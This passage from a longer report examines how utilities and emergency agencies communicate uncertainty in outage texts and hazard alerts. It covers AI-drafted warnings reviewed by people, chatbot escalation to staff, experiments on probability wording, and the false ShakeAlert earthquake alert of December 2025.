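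If an earlier text gave a time, the holding message also has to withdraw it, for example with "Please ignore the 3 pm estimate we sent earlier." Otherwise, a customer who received "3 pm" at noon and "assessing" at one o'clock may reasonably believe both.

A utility can also use a holding message to avoid committing to anything. If the 80% forecast for 10 pm in the noon outage is sound, withholding it leaves the fish owner and the family next door with less information. A holding message suits cases where the utility has good reason to distrust its forecast, and the utility should replace it with a real estimate as soon as somebody has one. Fountain's slides show what Duke sends but not how customers respond.

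### AI drafts that people send

Software can also draft a message while a person makes the final decision to send it. In October 2026, Grist reported that most US emergency management agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe many use it anyway, often through personal accounts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has used it to draft practice alerts. He would let a chatbot draft a real alert if he kept control of sending it.

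The argument for this division of labour is that people write poor warnings under pressure. As a rainstorm approached after the 2017 Thomas Fire in California, Santa Barbara County told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once, and the mudslide that followed killed 23 people. A person wrote that message, so human control alone does not guarantee a good one.

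Sutton, whose standard warning wording the previous section described, showed Grist what software can add to an alert. A New Mexico county had sent a flood alert that told people to evacuate but left out the sender, the location and who should go, and misspelt "breached". Sutton gave the alert to a model from EM1, a company that trained its software on her research. Within seconds, the model produced a version that named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater.

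The new version had blanks for the flood's location, the area to evacuate and the source of updates. Leaving these blank was right, because the original did not contain those facts and a guess could have sent people the wrong way. Someone who knows the river needs to fill them in. The model also dropped the mention of RVs from the note about the shelter at McGee Park, leaving only people and pets. A reviewer who read only the polished draft would not notice the omission, so the reviewer needs the original notes alongside the draft.

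EM1's executives claim, based on the company's own tests, that the model already outperforms almost any human emergency manager. The company has contracts with about a hundred agencies and school districts, but none uses the model to automate extreme weather alerts. The experts Grist cites also worry about who reviews the drafts. A seasoned manager may work faster with a draft, but an inexperienced one in a hurry won't know what is wrong with it. Having a person in the loop did not prevent the error on the Gulf Coast, where an official published a chatbot's inaccurate wind graphic.

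Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app in the United States, uses software to find possible emergencies, which people then confirm. Its volunteer reporters, many of them current or former firefighters and dispatchers, listen to up to 20 fire radio channels at once. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes the radio traffic and flags a possible new fire in under 30 seconds. A reporter verifies the fire before anyone gets an alert. During the Railroad Fire in Washington State in July 2026, this process led to the app's first overnight "Critical Alert", which sounds even when a phone is set to do not disturb.

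Verification is essential because the transcripts are still rough. On poor-quality audio, Google reports that the tool cut the share of wrong words from 38% to 22.34%. If a dispatch contains five words that matter, such as the road, the direction and the type of fire, and errors are independent, all five would be right only about 28% of the time at the lower rate. That is accurate enough to prompt a volunteer to listen to the recording, but far too inaccurate to justify a public alert. The reported figures are all Google's own, and they don't include how many flags prove false or how many fires the tool misses.

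Watch Duty's software therefore never sends an alert by itself, however high its confidence. A low-quality flag takes a volunteer a minute to check, so the software can use a low threshold for flagging, as long as the volunteers can keep up.

Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) assembled *CrisiText*, a set of about 100,000 warning messages for 13 kinds of crisis, from avalanches to attacks, to train models that help operators write warnings. They took descriptions of real events from a US government archive of alerts and a terrorism database, and used a language model to turn each into a sequence of events with a message for every step. They also generated three flawed versions of each message, with a poor tone, poor instructions or both, so that a model could learn the difference.

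Two crisis communication experts checked 1,000 of the good messages and found wrong advice in five. If that sample is typical, the full set contains about 500 such messages, though sampling error means the number could be anywhere from roughly 160 to 1,200. An error rate of 0.5% is low for a first draft, but it is a good reason to have someone read a message before it goes to a whole city.

The dataset is less helpful for restoration messages. The researchers left out official guidance on power outages and told the language model to avoid speculation. The resulting training data will therefore contain many messages telling people to move to higher ground and probably very few that say "80% chance by 10 pm". In the experiments, models handling a type of crisis absent from their training depended heavily on being given the official safety guidelines. An operator facing something new should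 therefore supply the relevant guidance with the request and not rely on the model's training.

*CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) extended the work to Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. Native speakers translated the messages for 1,000 events and changed the emergency number from 911 to 112. The researchers then trained one model on all five languages, and its messages resembled the human versions more closely than they had before training. Resemblance is a weak test of safety, since a message can match the human version almost word for word and still send people to the wrong side of the river. In a separate comparison, one native speaker per language chose between messages generated with more or less varied wording, and most often chose those from the least varied settings. All the messages came from trained models, so the comparison does not show that readers would prefer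 them to messages from a model without this training.

The person's job is harder when messages go out in several languages. An operator in Munich who reads no Greek cannot meaningfully approve a Greek draft, so an agency needs either a reviewer for each language or translations approved in advance. Length is a smaller problem. The English messages in *CrisiLangs* average 269 characters and the Greek ones 331, so a warning that fits the limit in one language may be too long in another, and someone has to decide what to cut.

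### When a chatbot should transfer the customer

A chatbot on a utility's website must first identify what the customer is asking, which adds a source of uncertainty that an outage text doesn't have. Many customer service bots sort each message into one of a fixed list of requests, called intents, such as "report an outage" or "ask for a restoration time". The software gives each intent a score, and the designer sets a cut-off below which the bot should not act on the highest-scoring intent.

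The usual next step is a clarifying question. The documentation for Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, describes a sequence called two-stage fallback. If the best score is below the cut-off, or the top two scores are too close together, the bot asks the customer to confirm its guess. A customer who answers no gets a chance to rephrase. If the rephrased message also fails these checks and the customer rejects the second guess, the bot moves to a final step, which can be a transfer to a person. Asking first makes sense because many low-confidence messages are just short or badly typed, and the customer can clarify them faster than staff could.

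The intent score measures how likely the bot is to have understood the question, which is separate from how likely the forecast is to be right. If a customer types "when will my power be back", the intent score may be 97% while the forecast of "by 6 pm" has only a 50% chance of being right. A bot that checks only the intent score will still answer 6 pm, so it needs a second check on the forecast. A clarifying question won't help, because the customer doesn't know when the power will return.

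The bot has to check each message against the fixed list of subjects that always go to a person before it scores the customer's intent. Suppose a customer writes, "Still off here and mum's machine is beeping." The bot might score "ask for a restoration time" at 0.48 and "report an outage" at 0.41. Because the scores are close, it would ask which one the customer meant, when the machine may be a ventilator on its last hour of battery.

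Newer chatbots built on large language models may have no list of intents to score. Their designers can still have them follow the same steps in the same order: check for danger, ask if the request is unclear, check the answer against the utility's current data, and transfer the customer to a person if any of these steps fails. The bot needs to pass on the conversation, the address and whatever it has already told the customer, so that the customer does not have to start again.

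### What the person needs to see

An alert that said only "low confidence, please review" would leave the dispatcher to reconstruct the whole case. In the noon outage, the system passes the forecast "by 10 pm" to a person shortly after 3 pm if nothing has changed. At 3:10 pm, the chance that the forecast is right is about 77%, and the handover might look like this.

| What the system passes on | In the noon outage |
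|---|---|
| The draft | "Power will probably be back by 10 pm (77% chance). Next text: 9 pm." |
| The claim in doubt | Power back by 10 pm |
| The reason for escalation | Confidence fell below 77.5%; no crew has inspected the damage |
| The age of the data | Wind reading 10 minutes old; last crew report: none |
| The deadline | 5 pm, when the utility has promised the next text |

The draft saves time, but a dispatcher who receives only the draft may just tidy the wording and send it. Naming the claim in doubt shows the dispatcher that only the 10 pm time needs investigating. Giving the reason for the doubt shows what would settle it, in this case a crew's first look at the line.

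The age should be measured from when the observations were made, not from the latest recalculation. The dispatcher also needs the rest of the forecast, including the 90% range and the odds for 2 am, so they can choose a different time instead of only accepting or rejecting the one in the draft.

How much the dispatcher can check depends on the deadline. A dispatcher with nearly two hours left can send someone to look, but one with ten minutes left may only have time for one phone call. The utility also has to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes with no decision, which is likely when a storm produces hundreds of such cases at once. The safest default for an outage text is a holding message with a new update time. If the system sent the original draft instead, customers would receive a claim that had been flagged as too doubtful to send, only because no dispatcher had time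 to check it.

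## What readers understand and do when a message states uncertainty

A customer who reads "80% chance of power by 10 pm" could understand the figure perfectly, distrust the utility for giving it, and still not charge a phone. Experiments on such messages measure four different things, and a message can improve one while worsening another:

- understanding: whether readers grasp how likely the event is
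- trust: whether they believe the forecast and its sender
- decision quality: whether their choices suit the odds and their own costs
- protective action: whether they take precautions

The last two are the easiest to confuse. Not taking shelter can be a good decision if a tornado is very unlikely to arrive, but a study that only counts how many people take shelter will record it as a failure.

The finding by Ripberger and colleagues in favour of simple probabilities combines the first three outcomes, so a study that found only better understanding counts as support, just as one that found better decisions does. The journal version of their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes more specifically that ordinary people can use well-presented probabilities and that these generally improve their decisions. Neither conclusion means that probabilities will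 lead more people to take precautions than a plain warning would.

### Understanding the number and the event

People who misread a probability often misunderstand which event it refers to. In several studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, many people could not give the researchers' intended explanation of a "30% chance of rain", roughly that it rains somewhere in the area on 30% of days like this one. But when Juanchich and Sirota (2018) offered a simpler answer, that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority got it right, so some of the apparent confusion came from the test. An outage forecast for one street and one evening should be easier to understand than a rain forecast for a whole region.

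Readers can also misunderstand what a range describes. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, by Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, describes an experiment by Savelli and Joslyn (2013) in which a bracket showed the range that had an 80% chance of containing the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F to 42°F. Some people took the two ends for separate forecasts, one of the daytime high and the other of the night-time low. A customer could similarly misread "Power between 3 pm and 10 pm" as meaning that the utility will supply electricity only during those hours. "Power should return at some point between 3 pm and 10 pm" is longer but harder to misread.

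People's interpretations of probability words vary more than their interpretations of numbers. US intelligence analysts who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" discovered that they meant different odds by it. The public can also understand a word differently from its official definition. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) cites a study by Fischer and Jungermann in which laypeople gave "rarely", "occasionally" and "frequently" different numerical values from those the German health agency had assigned to them. A forecaster might use "improbable" for a chance of 10% to 20%, but Ripberger and colleagues report that people often take it to mean something close to 1%.

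In experiments by Budescu and colleagues, readers without a key also tended to interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than intended. If customers do the same with the noon outage, they will think power is less likely to be back by 2 am than the utility means by "very likely" (90%), and more likely to be back by 3 pm than it means by "very unlikely" (10%).

Wording affects how people judge a forecast even when it gives a percentage. Ripberger and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a forecast more accurate when it stated the larger of two complementary probabilities, as in "70% chance of sun" instead of "30% chance of rain". People may therefore judge an "80% chance that power will be back" more accurate than a "20% chance that it will still be off".

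### Forty storms in a laboratory

Gulacsik and colleagues tested whether people can still use probabilities when the forecast keeps changing, as it does during a storm. They gave 489 students at the University of Washington 40 simulated storms, each with seven updates. At each update, the students estimated the chance of a tornado hitting their home and could shelter, decide not to shelter, or wait. They lost 303 to 447 points for sheltering, with the penalty rising at each update, and 1,500 points if they were hit without shelter. Students who finished with more points received more money.

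Each of the five groups of students saw a different type of forecast: ordinary tornado watches and warnings, a percentage, a range of percentages, a colour, or a colour with a range. The table covers four of these groups. The middle column is for storms in which the true chance of a hit was 25% to 40%.

| Forecast | Average overestimate of the chance | Points lost per storm compared with the best choice |
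|---|---|---|
| Percentage, such as 31% | 18 percentage points | 4.1 |
| Range, such as 25%–40% | 25 percentage points | 5.2 |
| Colour | 42 percentage points | 5.8 |
| Watch or warning | 34 percentage points | 6.7 |

Percentages did best on both measures, though not significantly better than ranges. Colours were poorly understood and led people to confuse how likely a tornado was with how much damage it would do, although they had been told that all the storms were equally strong. Adding a range to the colour helped, but people still overestimated the chance of a tornado by 34 percentage points in the same storms.

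The result for warnings weakens the case for one plain statement. A warning appeared only when sheltering was the best choice in the game, so students who simply obeyed it would have made no mistakes. But the group that relied on watches and warnings was more cautious than the odds justified, sheltering in 37% of storms, compared with 26% for those who saw a percentage.

The advantage was small. The gap between percentages and warnings was about 2.6 points per storm, or roughly 100 points over the session, which was worth about seven US cents. The students who saw percentages also made their final decision about a third of an update too late, while those who saw warnings decided about a third of an update too early. A delay of that size hardly matters for a power cut, but a similar delay during an earthquake alert could use up all the time available to respond.

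The participants were 19 years old on average, and most lived in a state where tornadoes are rare. Gulacsik and colleagues cite other experiments in which people with no more than a high school education benefited from numerical forecasts as much as people with college degrees, so the participants' age and education may matter less than the absence of real danger.

### Warning areas with and without probabilities

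The US National Weather Service marks a tornado warning on a map as a polygon. Everyone inside it gets the same warning, even though a tornado is more likely to hit some parts than others. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain polygon with five versions that showed probabilities, two in colour and three with numbers alone. In both experiments, people understood the chance of a tornado better and trusted the forecast more when they saw probabilities.

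The effect of showing probabilities on people's decisions depended on where the researchers drew the polygon's boundary. When the polygon covered everywhere with at least a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct shelter decisions at low probabilities and more at high ones. These effects cancelled out, so their decisions were no better overall than with the plain polygon. When the boundary was at about 30%, people who saw probabilities made better decisions overall.

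One likely reason is that 10% seems too low to act on. In interviews for the same project, people with experience of tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at 10%, but would look for more information and pass it on. A plain polygon drawn at 10% doesn't show that low number, so it may get people to shelter anyway. One drawn at 30% doesn't help someone just outside it, who might be wise to shelter at 20%.

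*The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues, 2020), an early report of this research, describes an experiment with online workers that found the same problems with colour as the Washington study. It may not be a separate confirmation of the 2024 results, because it seems to cover some of the same work.

*Effect of Providing the Uncertainty Information about a Tornado Occurrence*, by Miran, Ling and colleagues, found a much larger effect on protective action. The researchers recruited 50 people in public places in Akron, Ohio, and showed each person 84 maps with a dot for their location. Where the chance of a tornado was 80% to 100%, about 96% would shelter at once if the map showed probabilities, and about 76% if it showed a plain polygon. Where the chance was 60% to 80%, the figures were about 77% and 47%.

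These differences are large, but each person saw every kind of map. Someone who has just looked at a bright band labelled 80%–100% may find a plain polygon less alarming than someone who has seen only polygons. The areas with the highest probabilities were also the ones the tornado would reach soonest, so the results apply to people who face both a high probability and an arrival within 20 minutes. Further away, where the probabilities were lower, the plain polygon tended to cause more concern, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

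### Mock alerts on a phone

In *Combining Probabilistic Hazard Information Forecast Graphics with Wireless Emergency Alert Messages*, Bean, Takenouchi and Cruz tested messages that were closer to real phone alerts. They showed 31 people in Denver, in six small groups, tornado alerts printed on laminated paper at the size of a phone screen. Each alert contained the usual text, including what to do, and a map with coloured probability zones and a blue dot marking the reader's location. Participants wrote down what they would do, discussed it, then answered again.

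The 31 participants generally understood and believed the alerts. When the map showed a probability of about 90%, all of them intended to take shelter immediately. At about 50%, their first answers split 19 to 12. Bean and colleagues concluded that the maps did not consistently lead people to plan suitable precautions, and that the level of risk on the map could undermine the instruction in the text. A reader who sees an instruction to shelter beside a map showing an even chance has to decide which to follow.

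The sample is too small to estimate how a city would respond. No comparison group received the same alerts without the map, so the study can't show that the probabilities reduced anyone's intention to shelter. It does show how a number and an instruction in the same message can conflict.

Other experiments that Bean and colleagues review had mixed results. Childs and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 people in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and gave them a location with a 30% chance of a tornado. A plain polygon prompted more of them to act immediately than red shading or a written probability did. Jon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions and Reactions to Tornado Warning Polygons*, showed 145 people 22 scenarios. According to Bean and colleagues, shading the polygon by probability made little difference in that study. In an experiment by Shivers-Williams and Klockow-McClain (2020), categories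 such as "moderate" and "high" encouraged people to prepare more than percentages did, even when the percentages came with a category.

### How fewer people can shelter while decisions improve

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when their results are sorted by the probability tested and the outcome measured. Percentages can reassure people who face a 10% or 30% chance and alarm people who face a 90% chance, so an experiment that mainly tests low or middling probabilities may show less sheltering. An experiment that scores each choice by how well it fits the probability may show better decisions.

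The next table uses invented numbers for three zones of 100 households each. A household loses 3 units if it shelters and 10 if it is hit without shelter, so it should shelter if its chance of being hit is above 30%. After a plain warning, 75 households shelter in each zone, but the number varies by zone when the message gives a percentage.

| Chance of a hit | Shelter after a plain warning | Shelter after a percentage | Expected cost, plain warning | Expected cost, percentage |
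|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 40 | 250 | 180 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 350 | 380 |
| 90% | 75 | 100 | 450 | 300 |
| All zones | 225 | 200 | 1,050 | 860 |

Stating the percentage leads to less sheltering overall and worse results in the 50% zone, where the Denver participants disagreed. It still lowers the total cost, because everyone in the 90% zone shelters and fewer people in the 10% zone shelter needlessly. About 26 households would be hit without shelter, compared with about 38 under the plain warning.

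That last benefit depends on where people live. If the 10% zone contained 1,000 households instead of 100, about 80 households would be hit without shelter after the percentage and only 60 after the plain warning. The total cost would still be lower with the percentage, at 2,480 against 3,300. A researcher scoring decision quality would recommend the percentage, while an agency trying to keep casualties down would recommend the plain warning. (If a hit cost 100 units instead of 10, the plain warning would win on cost as well.)

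For tornadoes and earthquakes, where precautions take little effort and a mistake can be fatal, protective action is usually the better measure of a message. For most households in a power cut, decision quality matters more, because the consequences of acting or not acting differ between households. A household with a ventilator is an exception.

People can also give less weight to a stated probability when the possible event is severe. *Probability versus Consequences in Public Perceptions of Tornado Risk* describes "probability neglect", in which people rate an unlikely but violent tornado as riskier than a likely but weak one, even when the odds would favour the opposite ranking. A power cut is less frightening than a tornado, so customers may pay more attention to the percentage, but the tornado experiments can't confirm that.

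### Trust in numbers and trust in vague words

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, stated probabilities increased trust compared with plain polygons. The result was weaker in Gulacsik and colleagues' study, where students who had learned whether the tornado hit rated their trust at about 50 out of 100 with percentages and 43 with colours. Trust did not differ statistically significantly between percentages and ordinary watches and warnings. It is fair to conclude that percentages didn't damage trust in these studies, but not that they reliably increase it.

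Wiedemann and colleagues tested more directly whether stating uncertainty does harm, using texts about possible health risks from electromagnetic fields. In each of three experiments with students at three German universities, they compared a firm text with an uncertain one and told some readers why the experts were uncertain.

The first concerned whether radiation from mobile phones causes headaches. Readers had less confidence in the experts' competence when the text called this "likely" than when it presented the effect as established. The second concerned childhood leukaemia and power lines. One text gave 2,400 cases worldwide and the other gave a range of 100 to 2,400, but none of the readers' ratings differed, including those of risk and the experts' competence. The third concerned whether legal exposure limits protect people. Doubt about the limits made readers more afraid but did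 not reduce their trust in the limits, and explaining the doubt made the text harder to understand.

The range seems to have done less harm than the verbal doubts, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the format, because doubting whether a danger exists is different from doubting how many people it affects. The finding on explanations is a reason for caution about the four-part outage message, which explains that the forecast is uncertain because no crew has inspected the damage. But that explanation is one short sentence about something customers can picture, and it is much simpler than an account of gaps in radiation research. Wiedemann and colleagues also cite a study in which people preferred weather forecasts that explained their uncertainty.

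Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) compared words and numbers more cleanly in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of a numerical range. These figures were estimates of current conditions. Forecasting a restoration time is riskier for the sender because the customer will soon find out whether it was right.

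An experiment by Howe and colleagues, described by Wiedemann and colleagues, gives some support to the warning against broad disclaimers. People were more willing to accept a prediction of sea-level rise when it came with a best and worst case, but not when the message also said that scientists could not fully quantify the uncertainty.

### Missed forecasts and false alarms

The most important test of a hedge is probably how people respond after a forecast fails. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to pay for salting roads before a night that might freeze. Those who saw a probability made better decisions than those who saw only a single temperature, and they lost less trust as the forecasts became less accurate. People decided best when they saw both the probability and advice on what to do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) later found that adding a probability preserved trust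 better than reducing false alarms did.

These results support the assumption behind the three confidence bands that a wrong message does less harm if it was hedged than if it was stated plainly, but they don't support the specific amounts of harm assumed there. They also suggest that a message can include both a probability and an instruction, as in "80% chance of power by 10 pm. Keep your fridge closed." Unlike the instructions in the Denver alerts, this one makes sense whether power returns early or late.

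People in these experiments could learn from experience much faster than customers can. The students in the Washington study learned the outcomes of 40 storms in a single session. Suppose a household has one long outage a year and its utility gives a perfectly calibrated 80% forecast each time. Over five years, the household has about a 26% chance of seeing at least two of the five forecasts fail, and it could then easily decide that the utility's percentages are worthless. A utility could publish its record for all customers, but they may not trust a summary as much as their own experience.

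False alarms are the equivalent problem for warnings. Gulacsik and colleagues report that 58% of 132 tornado warnings between May 2011 and May 2014 had no tornado anywhere in the warned area. The fear is that people will stop responding. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher false alarm rates. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

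That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing places and periods, and the researchers could not observe why people died. Places with more false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how hard their tornadoes are to detect. Survey results are less worrying. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that their impression of the local false alarm rate did not match the real rate, and that the real rate did not predict whether they took protective action. People can hardly become complacent because of a rate they have misjudged, although a single memorable false alarm might still affect them.

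If a tornado passes two miles from a town, the forecaster may record a false alarm while residents remember a narrow escape. Gulacsik and colleagues describe the link between false alarms and trust as complex for this reason. An outage leaves less room for interpretation, because the power is either back by the stated time or it isn't. Experience with tornado warnings may therefore understate how much trust a utility loses when it misses a restoration time.

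### Hedged answers from chatbots

Hedging a chatbot's answers can make people less likely to accept its mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they copied fewer of its errors. The impersonal "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

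For a utility's chatbot, this suggests that a hedge should make clear whose knowledge is limited. "We don't yet know when your power will be back" makes clear that the utility is unsure, which "Restoration times may vary" does not. But the people in the experiment were calmly answering a series of medical questions, so the result may not apply to customers in an outage. A hedge also improves people's accuracy only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If the chatbot attached the same phrase to every answer, customers couldn't tell which ones were doubtful.

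### Restoration times given as a range

The students did well with ranges of probability such as "13%–24%", but this does not show how customers would read a range of hours such as "3 pm to 10 pm". The hours describe uncertainty about when an event will happen rather than about its odds, and customers must choose a time within the range to plan around.

In research on other risks, Johnson and Slovic, cited by Wiedemann and colleagues, found that people regarded the upper limit of a risk estimate as the most reliable figure. Customers who did the same with an outage would plan for 10 pm, when there is an 80% chance that it is over. But people can also anchor on the first number they read. If that number was 3 pm, they would plan for a time when there is only a 10% chance that the outage is over. Wiedemann and colleagues expected the lower figure in their leukaemia text to lower readers' sense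 of risk, but found no such effect. Until somebody tests this with real outage messages, putting the later time first is a simple precaution, as in "By 10 pm, possibly as early as 3 pm."

There is even less evidence about holding messages. In *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues reviewed 413 experiments and found that few dealt with deep uncertainty, in which nobody can give reliable odds. A utility usually faces deep uncertainty on the first night after a hurricane, when it has to tell people that it doesn't know.

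### Behaviour in real emergencies

None of these experiments took place during a real tornado or power cut, and evidence from real events suggests how much that could matter. In a study of the 2008 to 2010 tornado seasons (Nagele and Trainor, 2012, cited by Gulacsik and colleagues), people under a tornado warning were no more likely to take shelter than people in the same county outside the warned area. Unlike participants in a laboratory, who have nothing to weigh against an instruction to shelter, people at home can look out of the window and may be reluctant to wake the children.

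People also look for confirmation when an alert states no uncertainty. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an unhedged alert about an incoming ballistic missile, which told people to seek shelter and stated that it was not a drill. Bean and colleagues cite research by Ling and Oppegaard (2021), which found that 73% of recipients tried to confirm the alert with another source. Supporters of plain statements may still be right that uncertainty makes people check more, but any increase should be measured against the checking that a plain alert already causes.

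### A trial with real outage texts

A utility could settle much of this during ordinary storms, since it sends the texts anyway and can record what customers do next. It should vary the time and the percentage separately, so that it can tell which one caused a difference in response.

| | Time only | Time and percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier time | "Power should be back by 10 pm." | "Power should be back by 10 pm (80% chance)." |
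| Later time | "Power should be back by 2 am." | "Power should be back by 2 am (90% chance)." |

All four texts would use the same forecast, name the sender and promise the next update at the same hour. The utility should randomly assign one text to each outage rather than to each customer, because neighbours compare messages. It should leave households with medical equipment out of the trial and have a person call them.

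Each of the four outcomes needs its own measure. That evening, the utility could text customers a single question asking how likely they think power is to be back by the stated time. The next day, it could survey them about what they did, what it cost and whether they would do it again. Records of calls to the utility and visits to its outage map would show how many people looked for confirmation. To measure trust, the utility would have to follow the same customers into the next storm and see whether they still planned around its estimate.

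The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of customers normally phone the utility during an outage, and the utility wants to detect a fall to 18%. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the trial would need about 6,000 customers for each text. It would need more if customers in the same outage behave alike, as they tend to. If each outage affects 50 people and the correlation between their responses is 0.05, the requirement rises to about 21,000 customers, or just over 400 outages, for each text. Those outages should come from many storms, because otherwise one unusual storm could determine the result.

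Supporters of hedging predict that customers will forgive a missed 10 pm estimate more readily if the text gave an 80% chance of meeting it. This is the most important comparison, but it needs even more data because only one outage in five would miss that time. To detect a difference of the same size among those customers, the trial would need about 2,000 outages for each version of the 10 pm text. Exelon's three-utility study drew on about 34,000 storm outages in two years, so a large utility, or a few working together, could run the trial.

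## Whether the confidence score can be trusted in an unusual event

A trial with real outage texts would show how customers respond to "80% chance", but not whether the 80% is accurate. The confidence bands also depend on that accuracy. They send a doubtful claim to a person only if the software's confidence falls when its forecast is likely to be wrong, and this is hardest to guarantee when an event differs from those in the training data. If the software still gives an 80% chance of restoration by 10 pm in a flood unlike any on record, customers will get the same hedged text as on an ordinary windy day.

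### An alert for an earthquake that never happened

At 8:07 am on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. Police near the supposed epicentre had felt nothing. Phan (2025) reported in *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada* that USGS cancelled the alerts and took the earthquake off its website.

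Of the five stations behind the estimate, three had garbled communications, one had a broken seismometer and one had picked up local noise. In *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, Graff (2025) reported preliminary findings that a faulty power system at one Nevada station played a part and that the malfunctioning station caused the transmission problems. A scientist who works on ShakeAlert told her that the system should have discarded the bad data.

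Nothing about the estimate looked doubtful. In the automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025), the magnitude is 5.9 in the first message, at its peak and in the last message, well above the minimum of 5.0 for a Wireless Emergency Alert. A minimum of 5.5 would still have let the false alert through, and would probably have blocked an alert for the real magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, California, the same year.

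Earlier errors were mostly about the size or location of real earthquakes, and such errors continue. In June 2026, the first magnitude estimate for a 5.6 earthquake in Northern California was too high, which stretched the alert area as far as Reno, more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Unlike the December alert, which nobody needed, this one still went to people near the epicentre who needed it.

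ShakeAlert's past record gave little indication that such a failure was coming. Graff reported that the December alert was the first mistaken warning since public alerts began in October 2019. The system had sent 41 alerts by September 2023, but 41 alerts without a false one are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true false-alert rate of up to 7%. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update 2026* (2026) cites the Julian earthquake as a success because the MyShake app reached 20% of the closest phones within half a second of receiving the message, but speed in a real earthquake is little evidence of how the software handles bad data.

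### Why agreement between five stations was weak evidence

Five members of Congress wrote to USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking when there was none (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The five false readings had only three separate causes, which partly explains this.

As an invented example, suppose each of five neighbouring stations gives a false reading in one minute out of 100. If the errors are independent, all five will be wrong in the same minute about once in 10 billion minutes, or 19,000 years. Now suppose three of the stations share a data link that fails in one minute out of 10,000 and garbles all three readings. Five false readings then require only a link failure and two separate errors, which coincide about once in 100 million minutes, or 190 years, yet the software counts five stations in agreement in both cases. A network with 100 such groups would produce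 a false alert about every two years.

The same problem can arise in the noon outage. The street's smart meters, the outage map and the crew's job status may all show that power is back. If all three get their data from one server, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report.

Stations that record no shaking also provide evidence. After a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake, other working stations nearby should start to record shaking within seconds. But waiting for them uses up warning time. ShakeAlert predicted that the damaging waves would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message and Reno after about 12, so a three-second check would have cut Carson City's warning time by nearly half.

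The same check would do little harm farther away. At the speed implied by those times, the waves would have taken about 50 seconds to reach Sacramento and well over a minute to reach the Bay Area. A system could therefore alert Carson City at once and hold the alert for distant cities until more stations confirm the earthquake. A short delay would matter least in those distant cities, because people there would feel only weak shaking even if the earthquake were real.

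### Stricter filters and missed earthquakes

USGS has not announced a staged alert of this kind. In January 2026 it acknowledged that ShakeAlert's existing safeguards against such signals were "insufficient". It planned to improve them while keeping detection fast, including by changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. That analysis was preliminary, and no final technical report appears to have followed by October 2026, so outsiders can't tell which safeguard failed or whether the improved ones would have stopped the alert.

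The quickest remedy is to ignore the suspect stations, and operators temporarily disconnected some in Nevada after the false alert in December. But on 13 April 2026, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same county. *Sismo de 5.7 en Nevada* (Infobae, 2026) reports that ShakeAlert's alerts gave some people a few seconds to take cover. If operators had permanently disconnected the stations there, ShakeAlert might have missed this earthquake.

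Bad data also produced false reports in March 2026, when USGS's automatic detection system listed several earthquakes in California that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) gives their magnitudes as 3.2 to 3.8. No phone alerts went out this time, but all the reports were below the magnitude 4.5 minimum for sending them, so the lack of alerts is not evidence that the filters had improved.

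### Outage models in hurricane winds

Outage models fail differently, because accurate input can still lie outside their training data. In *Probabilistic and machine learning methods for uncertainty quantification in power outage prediction*, Arora and Ceferino (2023) trained the main types of model on data from 1,910 US cities and 60 utilities for three hurricanes: Harvey, Michael and Isaias (the 2020 storm, not the one that struck Florida in 2026). The models predict how many customers lose power, not when it returns, but restoration forecasts after a hurricane depend heavily on the amount of damage.

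One type, the random forest, sorts past cases into groups by wind, rain and other conditions, then predicts the average of the matching groups, so it can never predict an outage worse than the worst in its records. When Arora and Ceferino trained it only on New York and New Jersey, where no city in the data had winds above about 90 mph, its forecast rose to 58% of customers without power at that speed and stayed there at higher speeds. With Florida and Texas included, it reached 76% at about 170 mph. Engineering models of power poles put the chance that a pole fails near 95% in winds of about 155 mph.

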